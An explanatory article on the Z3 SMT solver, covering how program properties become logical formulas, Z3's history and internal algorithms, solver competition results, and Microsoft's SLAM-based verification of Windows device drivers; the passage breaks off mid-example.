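# The Z3 solver and industrial software verification: Windows drivers, cloud security and AI-written output

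## How a question about a program becomes a logical formula

Z3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver from Microsoft Research, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Engineers usually build SMT solvers into other tools, which translate a question about software into a formula and pass it to the solver. Microsoft has applied such tools to Windows device drivers, code that reads files and the network rules of its Azure cloud. Amazon Web Services applies them to the policies that control access to its customers' data. Researchers are also trying these solvers on code, proofs and rules written by language models. In each case, the solver checks only the formula, so the value of its result depends on how well the formula matches the software.

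### Satisfiability and theories

A formula of plain true/false logic joins variables with *and*, *or* and *not*. It is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. For example, "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable, with p false and q true, but "p and not p" is not. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with n. Even so, de Moura and Bjørner (2011) reported in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that solvers for this logic could already check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

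Programs, however, work on numbers, arrays and text. A theory fixes what symbols such as + and ≥ mean, and so rules out combinations that plain logic would allow. De Moura and Bjørner give the formula "not (a ≥ 3), and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)" as an example. If each comparison is treated as an unrelated true/false variable, the formula has a solution in which a ≥ 3 is false and a ≥ 5 is true. In arithmetic it has none, because any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3. SMT-LIB's official catalogue, *Theories*, covers integers, real numbers, floating-point numbers, arrays, strings and bit-vectors. A bit-vector is an integer of fixed width, such as 32 bits, that wraps around on overflow as machine integers do.

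*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines three possible answers from a solver. *Sat* means that the solver has found a model, which is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. *Unsat* means that the solver has established that no model exists. *Unknown* means that the search was inconclusive, perhaps because the solver ran out of memory or because its methods are incomplete for that class of formula, so the formula may or may not have a model.

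### Proof by failing to find a violation

A solver looks for one assignment that satisfies a formula, but an engineer usually wants to know that a property holds for every input. Barrett and colleagues state that a formula is valid in a theory, meaning true in every case the theory allows, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The tool therefore gives the solver the negation of the property. If the answer is unsat, no input violates the property, so it is proved. If the answer is sat, the model is a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property.

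Take the claim that the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, is never below the smaller of the two. Programs compute this midpoint all the time, for instance when they search a sorted list by halving it. SMT-LIB, the solvers' common input language, puts the operator before its arguments, so that x + y becomes `(+ x y)`; its designers wanted a syntax that machines could parse easily and cared less about human readers. Here is the negated claim over the non-negative integers:

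```
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const y Int)
(assert (>= x 0))
(assert (>= y 0))
(define-fun smaller () Int (ite (<= x y) x y))
(define-fun mid () Int (div (+ x y) 2))
(assert (< mid smaller))
(check-sat)
; unsat
```

The first line selects the most general logic that the solver supports. The next two declare x and y as integers. `Int` has no upper limit and includes negative numbers, so the script has to exclude negative values itself. `ite` means if-then-else and selects the smaller number. The last `assert` expresses the violation, which is a midpoint below the smaller of the two.

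Simple algebra confirms the answer. Suppose x is at most y. Then x + y is at least 2x, so half of it is at least x, and rounding down cannot take the result below x because x is a whole number. The case where y is smaller is the same with the letters swapped. So no pair of integers satisfies all the assertions, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs, more than testing could cover.

Now let x and y be unsigned 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255:

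```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const y (_ BitVec 8))
(define-fun smaller () (_ BitVec 8) (ite (bvult x y) x y))
(define-fun mid () (_ BitVec 8) (bvudiv (bvadd x y) #x02))
(assert (bvult mid smaller))
(check-sat)
; sat
(get-value (x y mid))
; for example ((x #xc8) (y #x64) (mid #x16))
```

The operators beginning with `bv` are the bit-vector versions of less-than, division and addition. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines m-bit addition as the true sum modulo 2ᵐ, so a sum that is too large wraps around. The values in the last comment are hexadecimal for 200, 100 and 22. The true sum, 300, does not fit in 8 bits and wraps to 300 − 256 = 44. Half of 44 is 22, which is below 100. Another solver might return a different pair, since the claim fails for every pair whose sum exceeds 255, which is 32,640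 of the 65,536 pairs, or just under half.

Both answers are correct because they concern different formulas, but only the second formula describes a machine with 8-bit arithmetic. A proof holds only for the encoding it uses.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described the same error in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bloch's own version for the Java library contained the error for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Bentley's proof assumed that the midpoint line computes the average of two numbers, rounded down, which is true of mathematical integers. Java's `int` values are 32-bit and signed, so a sum above 2³¹ − 1 turns negative, which can happen once an array has about a billion elements. The theory of bit-vectors exposes the fault, and de Moura and Bjørner give the counterexample in which both ends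 of the search range are 2³⁰.

Bit-vectors are the right default for machine code, although they usually make the solver do more work, but using them doesn't guarantee a correct encoding. Bloch's first fix for C and C++ let a signed sum overflow, and in 2008 a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. Wrapping signed arithmetic therefore encodes Java correctly but not C.

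### From code to a verification condition

In the midpoint example a person wrote the formula. For real programs a tool has to derive it from the code, and the method goes back to the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare proposed attaching logical assertions to programs. A precondition is what must be true before the code runs; a postcondition is what must be true after it. The midpoint computation, with both, looks like this:

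```
requires  x >= 0 and y >= 0
1   if x <= y then lo := x else lo := y
2   s := x + y
3   m := s / 2
ensures   lo <= m
```

The tool works backwards from the postcondition. For a statement S and a desired condition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition on the starting state which guarantees that S finishes with Q true. The idea is Edsger Dijkstra's, from the 1970s, and three rules are enough for this program:

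```
wp(v := e, Q)                 =  Q, with e put in place of v
wp(S; T, Q)                   =  wp(S, wp(T, Q))
wp(if b then S else T, Q)     =  (b => wp(S, Q)) and (not b => wp(T, Q))
```

The assignment rule looks odd at first, because it seems to run the wrong way. But if m is about to receive the value of s / 2, then "lo ≤ m" will be true afterwards exactly when "lo ≤ s / 2" is true now. The sequence rule allows the tool to take the lines one at a time, last line first:

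```
before line 3:   lo <= s / 2
before line 2:   lo <= (x + y) / 2
before line 1:   (x <= y      => x <= (x + y) / 2)  and
                 (not x <= y  => y <= (x + y) / 2)
```

The last line no longer contains the variables lo, s and m, only the inputs. The verification condition is the formula "precondition implies this last line". It is valid exactly when the program meets its postcondition from every starting state the precondition allows, under the chosen encoding of + and /. Its negation is equivalent to the formula in the first script above, with the if-then-else written as two cases, so the program is correct over the integers.

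The verification condition is not valid over 8-bit numbers, and 200 and 100 are again a counterexample. One fix is to change the code to x + (y − x) / 2, where x is the smaller number. This gives the same midpoint and never overflows. Another fix is to strengthen the precondition by requiring that x + y be at most 255, for which the bit-vector theory has a built-in overflow test, `bvuaddo`. The formula is then valid without any change to the code, but every caller must ensure that its inputs are small enough to avoid overflow.

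These rules do not cover loops. A loop may run any number of times, so the tool also needs an invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and stays true after each pass. A programmer often has to supply it. Real verification conditions also contain quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". For example, "this array is sorted" is a statement about all pairs of positions in the array. De Moura and Bjørner's lecture slides on Z3 also list axioms about how memory behaves and conditions on which parts of memory a procedure leaves unchanged as sources of quantifiers. Quantifiers are the main reason solvers return "unknown" on program proofs.

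### Where the formula and the program part company

The precondition and postcondition together form a specification, a precise statement of what a program, rule set or answer must satisfy. The specification above is weak because it does not require the result to be the average, so a solver will not check for that. If line 3 were `m := s`, the program would return the sum of the two numbers and still pass over the non-negative integers, because the sum is also never below the smaller number.

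Most software also depends on things outside itself, such as an operating system, a library, a network or a user. The checker therefore needs an environment model, a simplified formal description of everything the program interacts with. For example, x and y might come from a sensor whose manual gives a maximum reading of 100. If the environment model includes that limit, the 8-bit sum is at most 200, so it cannot wrap and the solver returns unsat. If a faulty sensor can deliver 200, the proof is still correct for the model but does not apply to the real sensor.

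A checker is sound if, given its assumptions, it never declares a false property proved. A sound checker can still pass a program that fails in the field if an assumption is false, as in the sensor example, where the false assumption came from the manual. Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a checker that never declares anything proved is sound. Engineers therefore also judge a tool by its false alarms, which are reported defects that are not real, and its missed defects, which are real defects it does not report.

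The encoding can make a tool miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The integer version of the midpoint claim misses the overflow. An unsigned 8-bit result can never exceed 255, but a checker that treats x + 1 as an unbounded integer will report x = 255 as a violation of that limit. A model of the environment can cause the same two errors. It leads to false alarms if it allows behaviour that never occurs in the real environment, and to missed failures if it leaves out behaviour that does.

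The solver also causes some false alarms. De Moura and Bjørner explain that Z3 handles many quantified formulas by heuristically choosing particular instances, and that this method can fail to refute a formula that has no model. If the verifier reports a possible error because it could not complete a proof, the user may waste time investigating correct code.

### Proving, bounded checking and bug finding

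How much these errors matter depends on what the engineer wants from the solver. In a proof, the formula has to cover every execution the specification permits, and the proof succeeds if the solver returns unsat. A flaw in the encoding or the environment model can make the solver return unsat for a defective program without warning, so the program appears to have been proved correct.

In bounded checking, the tool unrolls the program, or a design for it, a fixed number of steps into one formula. In de Moura and Bjørner's illustration the bound is 17, and the formula describes all possible executions of 17 steps. An unsat result means that no violation occurs within the bound, but the check misses a fault that first appears at step 18. Nobody has to find an invariant. For a program whose loops can never run more than 17 steps, the bounded check is a full proof.

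In bug finding, the useful answer is sat. One common technique, dynamic symbolic execution, collects the conditions along a single path through the code and has the solver find an input that follows it. De Moura and Bjørner use a greatest common divisor routine as an example and look for an input that makes its loop run exactly twice. For Euclid's method, which divides repeatedly and carries the remainder forward, the path formula simplifies to "x mod y is not 0, and y mod (x mod y) is 0". One solution is x = 2 and y = 4. The tool then runs the real program on that input, a check that a proof does not get. If the encoding was wrong and the program takes another path, only one test is wasted. If the solver answers unknown, the tool can move on to another path. However, many paths remain unexplored, so a search that finds no bugs does not show that the program has none.

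## The history and design of Z3

Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner began work on Z3 at Microsoft Research in 2006. In a 2019 Microsoft Research retrospective, *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover*, they write that two uses shaped its design: program verification and dynamic symbolic execution.

Z3 had several predecessors. The best known in program verification was Simplify, which David Detlefs, Greg Nelson and James Saxe wrote at a Digital Equipment Corporation research laboratory for tools that checked Modula-3 and Java programs. Around 2001, solvers for plain true/false logic (SAT solvers) became much faster. Newer tools, including CVC Lite, MathSAT, Barcelogic and Yices, put a SAT solver at the centre and attached the theories to it. De Moura worked on Yices at SRI International, a research institute in California, before he joined Microsoft.

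The first version of Z3 came out in 2007 with the same architecture. Slides by the Z3 team at Microsoft Research list its theories then as linear arithmetic over the reals, bit-vectors, arrays and uninterpreted functions, which are constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. The slides also list its first clients: Spec#, a dialect of C# with preconditions and postconditions; Boogie, the verifier behind Spec#; SAGE, which searched file-reading code for security bugs; and Pex, which generated test inputs for .NET programs.

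Z3 also had the push and pop commands that Simplify had made popular. Push marks a point in the list of assertions, and pop removes everything added since. A tool can assert F1, push, assert F2, check both, pop, assert F3 and check F1 with F3, without sending F1 again. This helps symbolic execution because many paths through a program begin with the same conditions.

De Moura and Bjørner described the solver in a four-page 2008 paper, *Z3: An Efficient SMT Solver*, and by 2019 Z3 had more than 5,000 citations. Microsoft at first licensed Z3 only for non-commercial use. Z3's public GitHub repository dates from 26 March 2015 and carries the MIT licence, which lets companies use and modify the code in commercial products. That year SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave its software award to de Moura, Bjørner and their colleague Christoph Wintersteiger.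 A Test of Time award from the ETAPS software conferences followed in 2018. In 2019 de Moura and Bjørner received the Herbrand Award for contributions to automated reasoning.

De Moura started Lean in 2013 and continued working on it after he moved to Amazon Web Services in 2023. Lean is a proof assistant in which a person or a program writes a proof and a small kernel checks every step. Z3 searches for the answer by itself, and by default it returns "unsat" without a proof.

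### Releases in 2025 and 2026

Version 5.0.0 came out on 17 July 2026. The Python package's listing, the Z3 Theorem Prover Project's *an efficient SMT solver library*, shows 5.4.1 as the newest release, dated 11 November 2026, and lists Audrey Dutcher and Bjørner as maintainers.

Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* describe recent changes to the solver. Version 4.14.0, of February 2025, added a local search engine for theories. The engine starts from a complete assignment and changes one value at a time to reduce the number of violated constraints, so it can find models but cannot prove that none exist. Version 4.15.0, of May 2025, strengthened integer arithmetic and added a small server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface through which language models call outside tools. Version 4.15.4, of October 2025, changed parallel solving so that processor threads divide up one shared search tree.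 Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner (2026) submitted a paper on this kind of parallel solving to the FMCAD conference. Version 5.0.0 made threads share any literal they find that must hold in every solution. It also added a theory of finite sets, with only partial support for some operations.

### Preprocessing

Z3 contains several engines. The default one, which most program-checking tools use, begins by simplifying the formula. It evaluates constants, substitutes known values and eliminates variables that an equation defines. For example, if the formula contains a = b + 1, Z3 can replace a with b + 1 everywhere and search only for a value of b. It must also record how to compute a from b so that the model it returns includes a value for a.

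Z3 next converts the formula into clauses, all of which have to be true. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is an elementary statement such as x ≤ y, or its negation. Multiplying out a formula can produce a huge number of clauses. For example, (a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or ... or (aₙ and bₙ) expands into 2ⁿ of them. Z3 can avoid this by naming each sub-formula with a new true/false variable and adding a few clauses that define the variable. The result then grows only in proportion to the original formula.

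The choice and order of these steps can greatly affect how long Z3 takes. The Z3 team's slides describe a problem that timed out until a customised strategy solved it in 0.05 seconds. The team notes that it could customise the strategy because it had the source code, so it gave users "tactics". These are single steps, such as simplification or translation into clauses, that users can run in sequence, repeat, or replace with another if one fails. Some tactics solve an easier version of the problem. One puts limits on unbounded integers so that it can represent them as bits. Any solution it finds also solves the original problem, but an unsat answer shows only that no solution lies within those limits.

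### Guessing and learning from conflicts

Z3 then passes the clauses to its SAT core, which treats each elementary statement as a true/false variable, regardless of its content. Separate theory solvers check whether the statements are consistent with one another. This arrangement is called CDCL(T), for conflict-driven clause learning with a theory T.

The core keeps a trail, an ordered list of the literals it currently treats as true. If all the literals of a clause but one are false, the last must be true, and the core adds it to the trail, a step called propagation. When nothing more propagates, the core tentatively assigns a value to some undecided statement. A theory solver can accept the trail, add a literal that follows from it, or refute it by returning a conflict clause, meaning that certain literals on the trail cannot all be true.

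After a conflict, the core works out which earlier choices caused it. It uses resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". The core resolves the conflict clause with the clauses that forced its literals to obtain a new clause that follows from the formula and the theory. It keeps this learned clause, undoes guesses until the clause forces a different value, and continues. If every clause is true and the theory solvers accept the trail, the answer is sat. If a conflict remains when there are no guesses to undo, the answer is unsat.

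*Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, illustrates the loop with the formula "(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0". Suppose the core guesses x > 0 and then y > 0. The arithmetic solver refutes the pair, because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum, and returns the clause "not (x > 0) or not (y > 0)". The core undoes the second guess and sets y > 0 to false. The trail now has solutions, such as x = 1 and y = −2. The arithmetic solver could also have prevented the second guess, since x > 0 and x + y < 0 already imply that y is not positive.

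A learned clause rules out far more than the one assignment that failed, and the shorter the clause, the more it rules out. A clause with two literals excludes a quarter of all assignments, while one with 50 excludes only one in 2⁵⁰. Theory solvers therefore try to return short conflicts.

Bit-vectors need little theory reasoning of their own. Z3 represents each one as a row of true/false variables and translates every operation into logic, a method called bit-blasting. For 2-bit numbers, x + y ≥ 2 holds exactly when the high bit of the wrapped sum is 1. That bit is the exclusive-or of the two high bits and the carry from the low bits, and the carry is 1 when both low bits are 1. Bjørner and colleagues report that the method has worked well for symbolic execution of 32-bit instructions, but that formulas with quantifiers and smart contracts with 256-bit words strain it.

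### Equality and functions

Z3 uses congruence closure to reason about equality and uninterpreted functions. It groups terms into classes whose members must be equal. When two terms are in the same class, it also merges the results of applying the same function to each.

Bjørner and colleagues give an example with three statements:

```
a = f(f(a))        a = f(f(f(a)))        a is not f(a)
```

The two equations put a, f(f(a)) and f(f(f(a))) in one class, and f(a) starts in a separate class. Since a and f(f(a)) are equal, applying f to both gives equal results, so f(a) equals f(f(f(a))). This merges the two classes, so a equals f(a), which contradicts the third statement.

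Z3 stores a reason with every merge, either an equation on the trail or an earlier merge of the inputs. This lets the solver trace a contradiction back to the equations that caused it and turn them into a conflict clause. It also logs each change so it can reverse the merges when the core undoes a guess.

Program checkers rely heavily on this theory. When a proof does not depend on what a procedure computes, the verifier can represent the procedure as an uninterpreted function, which is usually much easier for the solver to handle than the procedure's code.

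### Linear arithmetic

A linear formula may add variables and multiply them by constants, but not by each other. Z3's solver for such formulas, which Bjørner and Nachmanson describe in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, uses a version of the simplex method from mathematical optimisation. The solver keeps a fixed set of equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite. For x + y ≤ 0, it introduces a variable s with the equation s = x + y and the bound s ≤ 0. The equation is permanent, but the bound applies only while the literal x + y ≤ 0 is on the trail.

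Suppose the trail contains x + y ≤ 0 and then gains x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. The solver might start with all variables at 0. The bound x ≥ 1 raises x to 1, which raises s = x + y to 1, above its limit of 0. The solver repairs this by rewriting the equation as y = s − x and setting s back to 0, so that y becomes −1. It then processes the bound y ≥ 1. For y to rise, either s must rise or x must fall, but s is at its upper bound and x is at its lower bound. No repair is possible, so the solver negates the three bounds to form the conflict clause "not (x + y ≤ 0) or not (x ≥ 1) or not (y ≥ 1)".

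Simplex may return fractions, so integers require more work. A quick test checks common divisors. For example, 4x + 6y = 7 has no integer solution because the left side is always even. If the solver finds x = 2.5, it can split the search into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, or add a "cut", an inequality that excludes the fractional point but no integer solution.

Another technique tightens the inequalities so that rounding any solution to integers gives a solution of the original inequalities. Bjørner and Nachmanson give the example of 3x + y ≤ 9 and −3y ≤ −2. Rounding changes each variable by at most ½, so it changes 3x + y by at most 2 and −3y by at most 1.5. The solver therefore looks for a fractional solution of 3x + y ≤ 7 and −3y ≤ −3.5. It finds x = 0, y = 7/6, then rounds y to 1, which satisfies the original pair. Geometrically, the tighter system has a solution when a cube with sides of length 1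 fits inside the original region. In June 2026 Nachmanson added a variant that looks for the largest cube that fits, in a commit that lists the language model Claude Fable 5 and the coding assistant Copilot as co-authors.

Z3 gives each product of variables a name, such as m for x·x·y, and at first treats m as an ordinary variable. It then tries quick deductions, such as inferring m ≥ 12 from y ≥ 3 and x ≤ −2, before slower ones. If these deductions fail, Z3 can call a separate engine for polynomials over the real numbers.

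### Combining theories

Real verification conditions mix theories. For example, f(x + 1) = y involves both a function and a sum, so neither of the two solvers above can handle all of it. Nelson and Derek Oppen published a solution in 1979. Their method first introduces a shared variable u to split the statement into f(u) = y, which goes to the equality solver, and u = x + 1, which goes to the arithmetic solver. The solvers then exchange equalities between shared variables until one finds a contradiction or neither can derive a new equality.

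The solvers need to exchange only equalities because the two theories share no other symbol. The method also requires that any formula with a model in one of the theories has an infinite model in that theory. Under these conditions, solvers that can each decide the quantifier-free formulas of their own theory can together decide those of the combined theory.

Finding every implied equality can take a lot of computation, and sometimes no single equality follows. If x is an integer between 1 and 2, y is 1 and z is 2, then x equals y or x equals z, but arithmetic alone does not determine which. A solver may then have to try different ways of dividing the shared variables into groups of equal variables, and ten variables can be divided in 115,975 ways.

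Z3 avoids most of this work with model-based theory combination. While the arithmetic solver searches, it maintains a candidate model that gives each of its variables a current value. Z3 looks up which shared variables have the same value in that model and proposes only those equalities to the other solvers. A proposed equality is a guess like any other, so if it leads to a conflict, the core learns a clause and the arithmetic solver looks for different values. In a 2019 article, De Moura and Bjørner call the use of candidate models the key insight behind Z3 and credit it with speedups of orders of magnitude wherever they applied it, but the article gives no measurements for this claim.

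Equalities that do follow from the constraints are still worth finding early if this takes little computation. Bjørner and Nachmanson give a method for chains of simple equations, such as t − s = 1, w + t = 4, y − w = 2, y + z = 3 and v − z = 2. The solver follows the chain to establish that v and s differ by a constant. It does not have to add up the numbers to find that constant. Both variables are 3 in its current solution, so the constant must be 0 and v always equals s. Skipping the addition saves time when the constants are too large for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

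### One formula traced to unsat

The formula that requires x ≤ y, y ≤ x, and (f(x) ≠ f(y) or x ≥ y + 1) has no model. The first two conditions make x and y equal, so f(x) and f(y) are also equal, and x cannot be at least y + 1. The trace labels each statement with a letter.

```
A: x <= y    B: y <= x    F: f(x) = f(y)    G: x >= y + 1    E: x = y

clauses at the start:   A      B      (not F or G)

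1  propagate  A and B
2  guess      not F
3  guess      E               (the arithmetic model has x = 0, y = 0)
   conflict   (not E or F)                 learned as it stands
4  undo E, propagate not E
   conflict   (not A or not B or E)
   learn      (not A or not B or F)
5  undo not F, propagate F, then G
   conflict   (not A or not G)
   no guesses left: unsat
```

In step 1 the core must make A and B true, since each is a clause of one literal. In step 2 it guesses that f(x) and f(y) differ, which makes the third clause true. Both theory solvers accept the trail. The arithmetic solver receives only x ≤ y and y ≤ x, which x = 0 and y = 0 satisfy. The equality solver receives only f(x) ≠ f(y), which is possible as long as x and y differ.

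Step 3 exposes a conflict between the two solvers over x and y. Both variables are 0 in the arithmetic model, so Z3 proposes x = y. Congruence closure then merges f(x) with f(y), which contradicts the guess in step 2. The core then adds the learned clause "x ≠ y or f(x) = f(y)".

That clause forces x ≠ y in step 4, since the core still assumes f(x) ≠ f(y). The arithmetic solver finds a conflict, because x ≤ y and y ≤ x imply x = y. The core then resolves the solver's conflict clause with the clause from step 3. This removes E and produces the learned clause that A and B together imply f(x) = f(y).

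A and B are certain, so in step 5 the solver must retract its guess from step 2, and F becomes true. The original third clause then forces x ≥ y + 1, which contradicts x ≤ y. No guesses remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Z3 might take a shorter route by detecting right after step 1 that x ≤ y rules out x ≥ y + 1, or that the bounds fix x − y at 0. In other formulas, the proposed equality need not hold. For example, without the condition y ≤ x, the conflict in step 3 would make the arithmetic solver move to values such as x = 0 and y = 1, and Z3 would return sat.

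### Decidability and worst-case cost

A class of formulas is decidable if some program gives the right answer, sat or unsat, for every formula in it after a finite time. The theories that Z3 supports differ widely in this respect:

| Formulas | Decidable? | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain true/false logic | Yes | NP-complete |
| Equality and functions, no quantifiers | Yes | NP-complete |
| Linear arithmetic, reals or integers, no quantifiers | Yes | NP-complete |
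| Bit-vectors of a fixed width, no quantifiers | Yes | NP-complete |
| Linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers | Yes | At least doubly exponential |
| Polynomials over the reals with quantifiers | Yes | Doubly exponential |
| Polynomials over the integers | No | No limit |
| Functions with quantifiers | No | No limit |

For an NP-complete class, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case, as it does for plain true/false logic. Much of the difficulty in the simpler classes comes from alternatives joined by "or". If a formula only joins literals with "and", congruence closure runs in close to linear time, and linear real arithmetic can be solved in polynomial time. This is why CDCL(T) leaves the alternatives to the SAT core and gives the theory solvers lists of literals.

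If formulas combine quantifiers with uninterpreted functions, a search can in principle confirm every unsatisfiable formula, but it may run forever on a satisfiable one. With integer arithmetic added, no search can confirm every unsatisfiable formula.

A worst-case bound describes the hardest formulas of each size, which may be nothing like those a program checker generates. Solving formulas about equality without quantifiers is an NP-complete problem, but Yices2 solved all 3,821 such formulas in the 2025 round of SMT-COMP, the annual SMT competition, in less than half a second of processor time each on average, according to SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025).

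Decidability is also a poor guide to running time. Linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers is decidable, but in SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the LIA logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) the leading solver timed out on 66 of 300 formulas at the 20-minute limit. Equality with quantifiers is undecidable, yet SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) records that cvc5 solved 1,714 of 4,426 formulas. These shares depend on which formulas the organisers include. The theory does predict that no solver will be fast on every formula, so people who build checkers avoid quantifiers and products of variables where they can.

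### Z3 and its rivals

The main general-purpose alternative to Z3 is cvc5, developed mostly at Stanford University and the University of Iowa. Slides by the cvc5 developer Preiner (2022) list supported theories ranging from arithmetic and strings to sets and separation logic, which is used to reason about memory. cvc5 can also write out proofs for a separate checker, Ethos. Yices2, from SRI International, is especially fast on formulas without quantifiers. Bitwuzla, also from Stanford, specialises in bit-vectors, floating-point numbers and arrays.

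The 2025 results fit these descriptions. A variant of Bitwuzla came first on bit-vectors without quantifiers, solving 10,523 of 10,703 formulas, according to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025). Bitwuzla also led on floating-point arithmetic, with 1,751 of 1,849 against 1,697 for cvc5, according to SMT-COMP's *FPArith (Single Query Track)* (2025). On bit-vectors with quantifiers, however, SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) shows that cvc5 solved 952 of 1,040 and Bitwuzla 839. cvc5 had a wider lead on formulas that combine quantifiers, functions and machine arithmetic. SMT-COMP's *Equality_MachineArith (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists it at 5,168 of 8,931 and the runner-up, SMTInterpol, at 2,695.

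Small differences between solvers are also common. If x and y are integers, the formula traced above belongs to the QF_UFLIA class. SMTInterpol solved 286 of 300 problems in this class, Yices2 283 and cvc5 281, according to SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLIA (Single Query Track)* (2025).

Z3 itself is harder to rank because the parallel track of SMT-COMP (2025) had no entry under the plain name Z3. Z3-Parti-Z3pp, a solver derived from Z3, came first overall on non-linear arithmetic over both the integers and the reals. Z3-alpha, another relative, led on the 300 quantified integer formulas, solving 234 against 223 for cvc5. These results show that Z3's code is still a competitive base for solvers, but they do not rank Microsoft's own releases. SMT-LIB's record for one formula includes an older comparison, in which Z3 4.8.17 took 3.2 seconds in 2022 and Yices2 took 0.45, but a single formula is weak evidence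 of how the two solvers compare on others.

A company choosing a solver also has to consider whether it supports all the theories the company's tool needs, how easily the tool can call it, and whether it can handle the formulas the tool produces. No solver led in all these classes, which is one reason some companies run several on the same query and take the first answer.

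## Windows device drivers

A device driver is a program that connects hardware, such as a printer or network card, to the operating system. Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one faulty driver can crash or freeze the whole computer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites a study that attributed 85% of Windows XP crashes to bugs in kernel-level drivers.

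Many of these drivers came from outside Microsoft. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) reports that a Windows CD contained only about 500 drivers, while Microsoft's crash data showed orders of magnitude more in use. Driver developers had to master the Windows Driver Model (WDM), an interface of more than 800 kernel functions with complicated rules about when a driver may call them. Breaking a rule often causes a crash only later, which makes the cause hard to trace. Many errors also require a rare combination of events that testers seldom reproduce.

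Drivers were also a practical target for automatic checking. Most had fewer than 100,000 lines of C code, and most of the rules they had to follow concerned the order of events and depended little on data. The same rules applied to every WDM driver, so Microsoft could write them once and use them to check thousands of programs.

Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research began building a checker called SLAM in 2000. As a first test, a Windows manager gave them a known bug in the floppy disk driver, and SLAM found it in March 2001. Microsoft then built a product called the Static Driver Verifier (SDV) around SLAM and distributed SDV with the tools that outside companies use to write drivers.

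### Source code, rules and a model of Windows

SDV worked on the driver's C source and required no annotations from the developer. Microsoft supplied the rules. One of them requires a driver to acquire and release a spin lock in strict alternation. A spin lock stops two processors from changing the same data at once, and a driver that acquires the same lock twice without releasing it can hang the machine. In simplified form, the rule is a small program that runs alongside the driver:

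```
state := Unlocked

after KeAcquireSpinLock:
    if state == Locked   then error()  else state := Locked

after KeReleaseSpinLock:
    if state == Unlocked then error()  else state := Unlocked
```

SDV inserts this code after every call to the two functions. The driver breaks the rule exactly when some execution reaches `error()`, so SDV only has to check whether any execution can. The full rule keeps a separate state for each lock. Other rules cover, for example, whether a driver completes a request twice and which functions it calls while interrupts are restricted. The rules don't cover whether a driver does its job, so a printer driver that prints the wrong output could pass them all.

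By 2006 SDV had more than 60 rules, which had taken over three years to develop. Ball and colleagues started from the documentation and revised each rule whenever it produced a false alarm. Kernel experts often disagreed about details of the rules for power management and for devices that users plug in and remove.

SDV also needed a model of the driver's environment, because it analysed the driver without the Windows source code. Microsoft's engineers wrote this model by hand in C. One part, the harness, called the driver as Windows would. The other part consisted of stubs, short replacements for the kernel functions that the driver calls. For example, the stub for a function that allocates a hardware channel returned either "success" or "insufficient resources", and SDV checked the driver against both results at every call. A tester would have to exhaust the machine's resources at the right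 moment to see the second result.

A driver could be checked with either of two harnesses. The simpler one calls any of the driver's routines from an arbitrary starting state. A pass is therefore a strong result, but the harness causes false alarms if a routine relies on an earlier one to set up its data. The longer harness loads the driver, adds and starts the device, sends it a request, removes the device and unloads the driver. It causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to analyse.

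This combination exposed an error in the Windows XP parallel port driver, which had survived code reviews and extensive testing. If the user pulled a laptop out of its docking station while Windows was closing the port, the driver detected that the device was gone and marked the close request as complete. It then jumped to its normal exit code, which completed the same request again. By then, another thread might have been using the request's memory.

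### The SLAM loop

A driver's variables can take far too many values for a tool to examine every state, but a given rule usually depends on only a few of the variables. SLAM looks for those few automatically using counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which begins with a crude version of the program and adds detail only when a false error path shows that more is needed.

SLAM first translates the driver into a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only true-or-false variables. Each variable records whether a predicate, a statement about the driver's variables such as "state == Locked", is true. If a branch depends on something that no predicate covers, the Boolean program can go either way. It can therefore follow every path the driver can, plus some that the driver cannot. For a driver with 100,000 lines and one lock, the Boolean program has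 about 200,000 states, two per line, few enough to search exhaustively.

If the search finds no path to `error()`, the driver passes. Otherwise, SLAM uses a solver to check whether the real C code could follow the error path. If so, SDV reports the path to the developer. If not, SLAM finds a predicate that rules out the path, adds it to the Boolean program and searches again.

In 2010, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, in *SLAM2*, illustrated this with a short program, shown here in slightly condensed form:

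```
1   x := y
2   x := x + 1
3   if a > 0 then a := a + 1
4   if x == y + 2 then error()
```

The error is unreachable because x is always y + 1 at line 4. But a Boolean program with no predicate about x can take the branch to `error()`. Suppose the search returns the path that skips the increment in line 3 and then reaches the error. SLAM2, the second version of the engine, works backwards along this path and collects the conditions that would have to hold:

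```
before line 4:   x == y + 2
before line 3:   x == y + 2       and  not (a > 0)
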